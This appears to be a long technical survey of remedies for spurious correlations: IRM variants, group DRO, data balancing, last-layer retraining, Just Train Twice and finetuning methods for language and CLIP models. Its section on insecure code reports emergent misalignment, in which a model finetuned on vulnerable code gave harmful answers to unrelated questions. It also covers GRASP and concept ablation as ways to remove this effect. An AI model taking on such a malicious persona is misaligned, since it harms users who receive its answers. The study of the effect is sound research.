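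An average over an environment can still hide a few images that contradict the shortcut. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, extended the total-variation method in January 2026 to give such images more influence. A second network assigns a weight to each training image, and the weights in every environment add up to 1. The main network minimises, and the second network maximises,

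average of R^e + λ × average of |dR^e/dw| − β × average of KL^e,

where R^e is now the weighted loss. KL^e measures how far the weights in environment e are from equal, so a large β keeps them nearly equal.

With fixed losses and no penalty term, the best weights are proportional to e^(loss/β). On the coloured digits, the colour-only predictor has a loss of 1.90 on images whose colour is misleading and 0.16 on the others, so with β = 1 each misleading image gets 5.7 times as much weight. In the environment where misleading images make up 10% of the data, they get 39% of the total weight. Images with wrong labels also have high losses, so the method can emphasise annotation errors. Wang and colleagues report that it gave less excess weight to corrupted examples than did simpler rules that always emphasise a fixed share of high-loss examples.

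Their main test used artificial data in which the core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest version, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but at most 20% of the time at test. Worst-group accuracy was 68.4% for the full method and 60.5% when the weights were applied to the loss but not the invariance penalty. Although these are averages over only three runs, they support weighting the loss and the penalty in the same way, since a penalty based on unweighted averages can fail to reflect the images that the weighted loss emphasises.

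### Results under the same settings

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they depend so much on the starting point and tuning. Ramé and colleagues ran four of the methods with the same network, schedule and penalty weight, all originally chosen for IRM. The last column comes from a version of the task without label flips. No equivalent results are available for IRM Games or total-variation IRM.

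| Method | Year introduced | Training | Test | Test without colour | Test, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 2019 | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| V-REx | 2020 | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 95.3% |
| Fishr, all layers | 2021 | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% | 93.6% |
| Fishr, last layer | 2021 | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 95.3% |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | 2021 | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 93.5% |

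On the noisy task, IRM and V-REx differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same method. Fishr's lead is larger, but it shrinks when each method has its own settings. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the ERM phase and penalty weight for each method on test accuracy, IRMv1 scored 68.9%, V-REx 69.3% and Fishr 69.2%. From random starting points, all three scored between 53% and 54%, so the starting point made much more difference than the choice of penalty.

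The highest test accuracy in the table, from a version of Fishr, is misleading. That version scored eight points higher at test than in training, probably because it had learned to use colour in reverse, which helps only because the link between colour and label is reversed in the test set.

IRM did worse than ERM with clean labels, while V-REx and Fishr did better. IRMv1 is therefore a poor default for hand-labelled images, where the core feature nearly determines the label.

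The advantages were also small on real images. Ramé and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, which mainly test diversity shifts, and chose settings using data from the test source. Fishr beat ERM by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and IRM scored below ERM on all five.

### When nobody recorded the environments

All these methods require a label for the environment each image came from, and many datasets don't include these labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposes a way to infer them. The method first trains a reference model with ERM. It then holds that model fixed and divides the images into two groups so that the IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible. Finally, it runs an invariant learning method on the groups.

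This works on the original coloured digits because the reference model predicts from colour. The derivative in the penalty is −0.26 for images where colour predicts the label correctly and +1.47 for images where it doesn't, so the penalty is largest when the images are split into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Colour is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, a much larger difference than between the original environments, while shape is right 75% of the time in both groups.

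The same procedure can select the wrong feature when the labels are cleaner. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped instead of 25%, while colour still matches the label 85% of the time. Shape is now the better predictor, so the reference model relies on shape, and the images it gets wrong are the ones with flipped labels.

| Share of labels flipped | Feature the reference model follows | Shape right, in each inferred group | Colour right, in each inferred group | Invariant feature |
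|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Colour | 75% and 75% | 100% and 0% | Shape |
| 10% | Shape | 100% and 0% | 85% and 85% | Colour |

In the second case, an invariant learner would discard shape and keep colour, although ERM would follow shape. Creager and colleagues found that their method worked well with high label noise and poorly with low noise. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem using PI, a related method also designed to find the feature an ordinary model overlooks. PI scored 70.9% on the original task but only 51.0% on a version in which shape was more predictive than colour. ERM scored 71.7% on that version, using the frozen features described above. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong, also depends on the first model having learned the shortcut.

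A better inference algorithm cannot remove this dependence. In *ZIN* (2022), Lin and colleagues proved that it is generally impossible to identify invariant features from pooled data without further information. To see why, suppose there are two equally large environments, and that shape and colour are independent given the label.

| | Shape right, in each environment | Colour right, in each environment | Both right in the pooled data |
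|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 80% and 80% | 90% and 70% | 64% |
| Second case | 90% and 70% | 80% and 80% | 64% |

Shape is invariant in the first case and colour in the second. In the pooled data, however, each feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both cases, and each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in one case as in the other. A method that receives only the pooled images and labels must treat the cases identically, so it will be wrong in one of them. Assuming that the easier feature is spurious would determine which feature to use, but that assumption is sometimes false. In CelebA, for instance, hair colour is the core feature.

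Lin and colleagues therefore infer the environments from auxiliary information, such as when or where each example was collected. The core feature's relation to the label must stay the same however this information divides the data, and each spurious feature's relation to the label must change under at least one division. The camera, date or source of a photograph might meet both conditions, so these records are worth keeping when assembling a dataset for finetuning.

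## Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

An invariance penalty relies on differences between environments to identify the spurious feature. If colour is already known to be spurious and can be recorded for each image, a more direct remedy is to change the data or its weights until colour no longer predicts the label. On Colored MNIST, this means giving each combination of colour and label the same total weight. Colour then predicts the label correctly half the time, so its log-odds are zero, while shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time. The best predictor on the balanced data therefore uses only shape.

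Some remedies of this kind change only the network's last layer. They are based on the claim that a network often learns the core feature in ordinary training but gives it too little weight.

### Weights for 950 majority and 50 minority images

Suppose colour agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 training images and disagrees in 50. *Subsampling* discards 900 randomly chosen majority images and trains on the remaining 100. *Reweighting* keeps all the images but counts each minority image 950/50 = 19 times as much as a majority image, usually by drawing it 19 times as often.

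*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one. Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. If L_g is the group's average loss, a training step consists of two updates:

q_g ← q_g × e^(η × L_g), then divide every weight by their sum;

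parameters ← parameters − learning rate × Σ q_g × (gradient of L_g).

The number η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose η is 0.1 and the model relies on colour, with a loss of 0.05 on the majority and 3 on the minority. If the two weights start equal, the minority's share of the weight rises to 57% after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 95% after ten steps.

| Method | Images used | Weight of a minority image relative to a majority image | Minority share of the total weight |
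|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1,000 | 1 | 5% |
| Subsampling | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| Reweighting | 1,000 | 19 | 50% |
| Group DRO, at the start | 1,000 | 19 | 50% |
| Group DRO, after ten steps | 1,000 | about 360 | 95% |

In practice, the minority group's loss falls as the model improves on it, and the weights stop changing once the two groups' losses are equal. With two classes there are four groups instead of two, in this case with 475, 475, 25 and 25 images, but the arithmetic is the same.

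### Why reweighting needs regularisation

These weights multiply the losses, so they have little effect once a network has fitted every training image and all the losses are close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks using group DRO with standard settings. Training accuracy was 100% in every group, but worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the same as with ERM.

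Group DRO worked when the network could no longer fit the training set perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Stopping training early gave 86.0% and 88.3%. The same restrictions made ERM worse, because a network that cannot fit every example loses accuracy on the minority first. With the strong penalty, ERM scored 21.3% and 37.8%.

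Small groups also lose more accuracy from training to test. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss when choosing the worst group, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Subsampling depends less on such restrictions. Unlike reweighting, it removes the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, because the two groups are about equally hard to fit once they are the same size.

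*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. The table gives their best results on the image datasets.

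| Method | Needs group labels for training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Subsampling used 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and about 5,500 of the 162,770 in CelebA. It roughly matched group DRO on both, and an epoch took about an eighth of the time. Group DRO clearly beat it only on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, scoring 78.0% against 68.9%. The spurious feature there is a negation word, which few of the pairs contain, so balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a mild correlation.

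The ERM row is the most surprising, because Sagawa and colleagues had reported only 60.0% and 41.1% for ERM with standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues used the same kind of pretrained network but tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which also requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. A small validation set with group labels may therefore be more useful than group labels for the whole training set.

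### Retraining the last layer

A validation set with group labels can be used to train a new last layer as well as to select a model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first checked whether the finetuned network had learned the core feature. A ResNet-50 finetuned on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it scored 93.7%. A network finetuned only on birds with grey backgrounds did little better, at 95.5%. So the first network could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds led it to misclassify some of them.

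Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, has five steps:

1. Finetune the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each of the others.
3. Freeze the network, run these images through it, and record the inputs to its last layer. Rescale each of these features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
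4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, minimising the average loss + λ × Σ|wⱼ|, where the wⱼ are the weights on the features. Choose λ by worst-group accuracy, fitting on one half of the held-out images and measuring on the other.
5. Repeat the fit for ten random balanced subsets, average the weights, and measure worst-group accuracy on separate test images.

The penalty in step 4 sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, far more than the number of balanced images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

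| Dataset | Images in each balanced subset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 500 | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | about 700 (estimate) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The CelebA estimate assumes that blond men, the smallest group, make up 0.85% of the roughly 19,900 validation images, as they do in the training set. The ten subsets differ, so the method uses more distinct images in total than the table shows.

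The new layer should be trained on images that the network has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%. A network that has memorised its minority images produces features for them that new minority images do not have. In support of this explanation, accuracy rose to 89.0% when they removed images of blond men from the network's training data and used them only to train the last layer.

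Retraining the last block of layers on the balanced images, rather than just the last layer, lowered worst-group accuracy to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, presumably because a few hundred images are not enough to fit so many parameters.

The method also works when colour is the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on a version of Colored MNIST with clean labels, five colours and five classes of two digits each. They then fitted a new last layer on digits with random colours.

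| How often colour matches the class in training | ERM, worst group | With a new last layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

With no colour correlation, ERM scored 94.5%. So at correlations up to 95%, nearly all the lost accuracy could be recovered from a network that mostly classified by colour.

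The last row is weaker evidence that the network had learned shape, because a new last layer can also extract a feature the network never needed if its other features carry some information about it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this on pictures that stack a digit above a second image, like those of Shah and colleagues. They trained a network on the digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the second image. Its accuracy was 92.1% on coats and dresses and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Networks trained on the full pictures, with the digit and second image perfectly correlated, did about equally well, so they had apparently learned nothing extra about the second image. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the recovered accuracy was clearly higher than in the digits-only control.

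### What pretraining and architecture make recoverable

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to test whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%. No group-robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets once both had retrained last layers. Retraining the last layer of the best group DRO models did not improve them, which suggests that the layer's weights were already close to optimal.

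This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that most of the forgetting happens in the last layer. It also means someone who has already finetuned a model with ERM does not have to start again.

The choice of pretrained model made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues finetuned 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy before retraining. Transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, performed best, reaching 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

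Pretraining matters most when the finetuning set is small. Without it, Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. When they instead kept the pretrained features fixed and fitted only a last layer, the model reached 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA, so finetuning had added little for birds but a lot for hair colour. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. High scores on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform on a task that pretraining has not covered.

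### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't use group labels in training. The method trains a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collects the training images it gets wrong. If the first model follows the spurious feature, these should be mostly minority images. The method then trains a second model on a dataset that contains each misclassified image λ times and every other image once.

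Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. On Waterbirds, the first model's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the error set. More than half of the set were waterbirds on *water*, where the background is not misleading. The first model often gets these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Part of the method's benefit therefore comes from balancing the classes, which doesn't require a first model. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting by class beat Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average, and well-tuned ERM came within 0.6 points of it.

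The value of λ also matters. On the original Colored MNIST, a first model that followed colour exactly would misclassify the 15% of images with misleading colours. Setting λ to 85/15, or about 5.7, would make colour uninformative. Above 17, colour would be a stronger predictor of the label than shape, but in the reverse direction.

The first model must have learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one, so its training time matters. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked, but accuracy dropped with shorter or longer training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) derives conditions under which a network's outputs early in training separate the majority from the minority. In the very first phase, the spurious feature must be strongly correlated with the label and larger in magnitude than the core feature. In a slightly later phase,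 it must be less noisy than the core feature. Colour on digits probably meets these conditions, but a subtle background might not. In the staircase tasks of Qiu and colleagues, the network learned both features together, and its errors identified the minority poorly.

*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) describes a method meant to keep the first model from learning the minority examples. During training, it adds a separate trainable number to the network's output for each class and training image. These numbers can fit an image that contradicts the shortcut, which reduces the pressure on the network to learn the core feature. The method removes the numbers before collecting the model's errors.

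Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Suppose that, in the example with 950 and 50 images, colour follows the digit's true class and annotators mislabel 10% of the images at random. A first model that follows colour gets 95 mislabelled majority images wrong, but only 45 correctly labelled minority images wrong. The second model then trains mainly on extra copies of mislabelled images. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes this failure and proposes correcting the labels before collecting the first model's errors.

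Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group labels for only 119 validation images were enough, but labels for about 60 were not. Both Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining still appear in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from.

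### Large learning rates

A simpler way to give minority images more influence is to raise the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on Colored MNIST with misleading colours on 2.5% of the images. Accuracy on test images without the colour correlation rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. They found the same pattern when they finetuned a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA.

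Their explanation is that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while they still depend on colour, so the network misclassifies minority images with high confidence, which the logistic loss penalises heavily. With 950 majority images at a margin of +1 and 50 minority images at −1, the minority contributes 18% of the total loss. At margins of +4 and −4, it contributes 92%. The effect resembles reweighting, but needs no group labels. In the experiments, the largest share of the loss that minority images reached during training correlated strongly with the final accuracy. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a third factor could raise both.

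Changing the learning rate takes almost no effort, and Barsbey and colleagues found it at least as effective as changing the batch size, the momentum or the weight penalty. But they studied only tasks in which the core feature fully determines the label. In the original Colored MNIST, many of the confident errors would be unavoidable because some labels are flipped. The finding also concerns ordinary training and may not carry over to reweighted training. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the best runs of group reweighting and group DRO on both image datasets used the *smallest* learning rate tested.

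### Missing minority images and unnamed features

If colour agrees with the label in every training image, there is no minority group to reweight, subsample or track with group DRO. Just Train Twice doesn't help either, because a first model that follows colour makes no errors to upweight, apart from mislabelled images. Last-layer retraining can still work if minority images are available from elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the finetuning data and used them only to fit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. These gains depended on features that could already distinguish the classes. On the stacked digits and photographs, with a perfect correlation and no pretraining, a new last layer could not classify the photographs well.

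Researchers can sometimes make the missing images. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet model on pictures of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The model then classified 11.2% of such pictures by background, down from 14.8%. To reduce reliance on texture, they retrained the last layer on images with altered textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised that share to 81.4%, so retraining only the last layer achieved just part of the possible improvement.

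A more basic obstacle is that somebody has to define the groups, and they may leave out a spurious feature that nobody has named. Suppose the images in a bird dataset also have a watermark that matches the label 95% of the time and is independent of the background given the label. After the backgrounds are balanced, the watermark still matches the label 95% of the time, and a new last layer fitted on those images may rely on it. Worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background would not reveal the problem. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the results of group DRO, resampling and Just Train Twice all depended heavily on the choice of subgroups. When the researchers selected models without subgroup labels, Just Train Twice improved on ERM only on MNIST.

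## Remedies built for finetuning language and vision-language models

Balancing a text dataset is often impractical because almost any property of wording, tone or source could predict the label. Naming the intended feature in the prompt works only for some models. Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that use the pretrained model, the change finetuning makes to it, or extra data that is easy to produce.

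### Sources of text as environments

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, adapted IRM Games to models that predict a missing word from its context. The environments are different sources or versions of text. They share the body of the language model as their representation, and each has its own output layer as its classifier. As in IRM Games, the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training takes a batch from each environment in turn and updates only that environment's output layer and the shared body.

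They continued training two small pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. In the first experiment, one environment was clean Wikipedia articles and the other was full web pages, including the HTML. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, on clean articles. RoBERTa's perplexity was 3.93 after ordinary training and 3.66 after invariant training. An ensemble that updated every output layer on every batch reached 3.79, so about half of the gain came from having several output layers.

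The second experiment concerned gender. One environment was ordinary text, and in the other the researchers swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she". They then hid the gendered words in test sentences and scored how strongly the model preferred one gender's word over the other, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (certain). DistilBERT started at 0.39, equivalent to giving one word a probability of 85% and the other 15%. Ordinary training removed most of the preference only when the two environments were about the same size. Invariant training did as well when the swapped text was a tenth the size of the original.

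Part of this advantage may come from balancing the data. The method draws the same number of batches from each environment, so the swapped text makes up half of the training data even when there is little of it. Gender would also be uninformative for an ordinary model trained on the same alternating batches.

In the third experiment, the environments were 11 kinds of text, such as film subtitles and news, and the researchers tested the models on nine other kinds. DistilBERT's perplexity fell by 22% on new text of the kinds used in training (from 26.02 to 20.25), but by only 4% on the unseen kinds (from 31.52 to 30.32). This is weak support for the theory, because an invariance method should help most on unseen kinds of text. Peyrard and colleagues leave open how to choose environments for a given task.

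### Caption words as environments

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image's features resemble those of its own caption more than those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The text features for each class therefore correspond to the classifier w in IRM, and the image encoder corresponds to Φ.

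Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, built a training method on this parallel. An environment is a word or phrase in the caption that describes the setting or style, such as "in the forest" or "oil painting". A language model goes through a large collection of captions and extracts one object and one environment term from each. Training then continues on two versions of the data:

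loss = contrastive loss on captions without environment terms + λ × contrastive loss on the original captions.

The method can also swap captions between images of the same object. An image of a dog in a forest and one of a dog in a kitchen then have the same target text, which makes the image encoder less likely to encode the forest.

Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this objective is equivalent to IRM. The proof assumes that the features separate into a part for the class and a part for the environment, which is much of what the method is meant to achieve. It also concerns predictors whose loss approaches zero in every environment. Ahuja and colleagues showed that IRM's constraint may no longer rule out a spurious feature in that case, so equivalence to IRM may not guarantee that the objective does.

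The researchers measured accuracy on five collections of photographs, drawings and other images, without training on any of them. The retrained CLIP averaged 88.0%, compared with 83.4% for ordinary CLIP. With a smaller image encoder, the retrained model averaged 83.6%, a drop about as large as the gap between retrained and ordinary CLIP. The list of environment terms also included "cartoon", "sketch", "clipart" and "quickdraw", which are the names of domains in the test collections. The method therefore used information about the test conditions that would not be available in an unfamiliar setting.

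These collections mainly test diversity shifts, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles a colour shortcut. To use the method against such a shortcut, a practitioner would have to add colour words to the list of environment terms, but captions often don't mention colour. *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* describes a different approach, which estimates a linear map from CLIP's features to the invariant ones. It needs interventional data, in which somebody has deliberately changed some factors.

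### The pretrained model as a second view

Many finetuning datasets have only one source. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the pretrained model in place of a second environment. They represent each text twice, once with the frozen copy and once with the model being finetuned, and train a small network to extract features that are nearly the same from both representations. The frozen copy was not trained on the task's labels, so features that finetuning has altered to exploit a shortcut should match less well.

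A second set of features, Φ (not the Φ in IRM), comes from the model's first layer and captures surface details such as individual words. The final classifier receives both C and Φ, but the method replaces each text's Φ with that of other texts in the batch, repeats this 20 times, and averages the predictions. A text's own surface details therefore can't influence its prediction through Φ.

To test this, the researchers inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" into reviews, so that the apparent source matched the sentiment in 90% of the training data. They then finetuned BERT and varied how often the two matched in the test data. The table shows F1 scores, which are close to accuracy here because the two classes are balanced.

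| Method | Source matches in 90% | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 91.4% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Averaging the weights over training | 91.3% | 69.6% | 47.4% |
| Causal finetuning | 90.6% | 70.1% | 49.2% |

Causal finetuning gained 11 points over ordinary finetuning under the strongest shift. Weight averaging, a general technique that doesn't target shortcuts, gained almost ten. With a score of 49.2%, the causally finetuned model still followed the source in more than half of the reviews where source and sentiment conflicted. When Yu and colleagues gave the method two identical views instead of a frozen and a finetuned one, the score fell back to 37.2%, which is good evidence that the frozen copy produces the modest gain.

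### Insecure code and concept ablation

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned a coding model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as those about ethics or personal advice. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when they kept the insecure code but framed the requests as educational.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, interpret this as shortcut learning. The training data was generated under instructions to include hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Every example therefore combined the intended task, writing insecure code, with an unintended property, a malicious persona. Nothing in the data separated the two, and the persona affected answers on every topic. Training on digits that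 are all red presents the same problem, because no example shows the task without the spurious feature.

Casademunt and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 called *concept ablation finetuning*. It starts from a direction v in the model's activations that somebody has identified with the unwanted concept. During finetuning, it replaces each activation h at the chosen layers with

h − (h · v)v,

where v has length 1. This sets the component along v to zero, so training cannot reduce the loss by using the concept.

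The method has two drawbacks, according to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. Someone has to know the concept in advance, but emergent misalignment, for example, was unexpected. The method also removes everything the pretrained model represented along v, including information the task may need. For instance, a code review model might need to recognise malicious intent.

### GRASP and the largest direction

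Their own method, GRASP, finds the direction without labels and leaves the existing representation in place. It works on LoRA finetuning, which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction ΔW. *Singular value decomposition* writes such a correction as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part detects one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output, and the singular value σ gives its strength. GRASP has three stages:

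1. Finetune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, save the strongest pair of patterns, u₁ and v₁. Discard the finetuned model.
3. Finetune again from the pretrained model. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient G with G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

If u₁ and v₁ both pointed along the first coordinate, the third stage would keep the top-left entry of the matrix at its pretrained value while the other entries trained freely. The model would keep whatever it already computed with that entry, but finetuning could not add to it.

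The method depends on three assumptions. The spurious property must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied, so that its average gradient is spread over many directions of similar strength. The pretrained model must not already associate the spurious property with the task, so that learning this association produces a larger gradient than learning the task does.

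Let a be the average strength of the spurious gradient, t the size of the task's average gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the saved direction and the true spurious one is at least

1 − 2t/(a√r) − a term that shrinks with the number of examples.

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. In a large dataset, if the spurious gradient is five times as strong as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92. If the task covers only one direction, this lower bound drops to 0.60. With one direction and a spurious gradient half as strong as the task's, the bound is −3, which guarantees nothing.

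The insecure-code experiment was repeated on a model with 32 billion parameters, which answered eight general questions 100 times each. In the table, a high score for vulnerable code means that finetuning kept its intended effect. The model scored 39.9% before finetuning.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
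| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Blocking gradients along a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the fourth method, much of the misalignment had returned after a second epoch. That method differs from GRASP only in how it finds the direction, so GRASP's direction was more effective than the labelled one. Still, zero misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and eight questions cover only a narrow range. GRASP also took more training, with three epochs after the initial finetuning run.

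GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model finetuned on bad medical advice. On medical questions, the model followed the style of its training data as closely as it did after ordinary finetuning. Removing the direction only at inference reduced misaligned answers to 0.3% but also disrupted the model's answers to medical questions.

The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the posts leaning to the political right. Ordinary finetuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. Both methods made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn. The quality of its financial content fell from 1.69 out of 5 before finetuning to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary finetuning.

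### Removing the smallest directions instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They finetuned all the weights of three language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and then subtracted the pretrained weights from the finetuned ones. They kept only the largest singular values of this difference and added the result back to the pretrained weights. The method requires no further training.

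Their four datasets contained natural shortcuts. In CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, toxic labels often coincide with mentions of particular identity groups. In the other three, pairs of texts that share many words usually have the same label. The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, and looked for the largest reduction in that gap that lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. The gap shrank in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 23% to 68%. Their abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is only about threefold. The best settings kept between 5% and 20% of the singular values.

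Removing the largest directions instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and removing random ones gave results in between, so the order of the directions matters. The method still needs some labels, because choosing how much to remove in this way requires measuring the gap between groups.

Removing part of the update also moves the model back towards its pretrained state, which may have been less biased. Sun and Troitskii accept that this could explain some of the improvement, but they cannot say how much.

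### Why the two claims can both hold

GRASP treats the largest direction as the shortcut, while truncation keeps the largest directions because they contain the information needed for the task. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this disagreement.

| | GRASP | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of finetuning | LoRA, with corrections of rank 16 or 32 | All weights |
| Spurious feature | A persona or political slant shared by all or most examples | A cue that predicts the label in many examples but not all |
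| Task | Varied writing, much of it already familiar to the model | One classification rule |
| Harm | Changed behaviour on unrelated topics | Errors on minority groups |
| Supposed place of the shortcut | Largest direction | Smaller directions |

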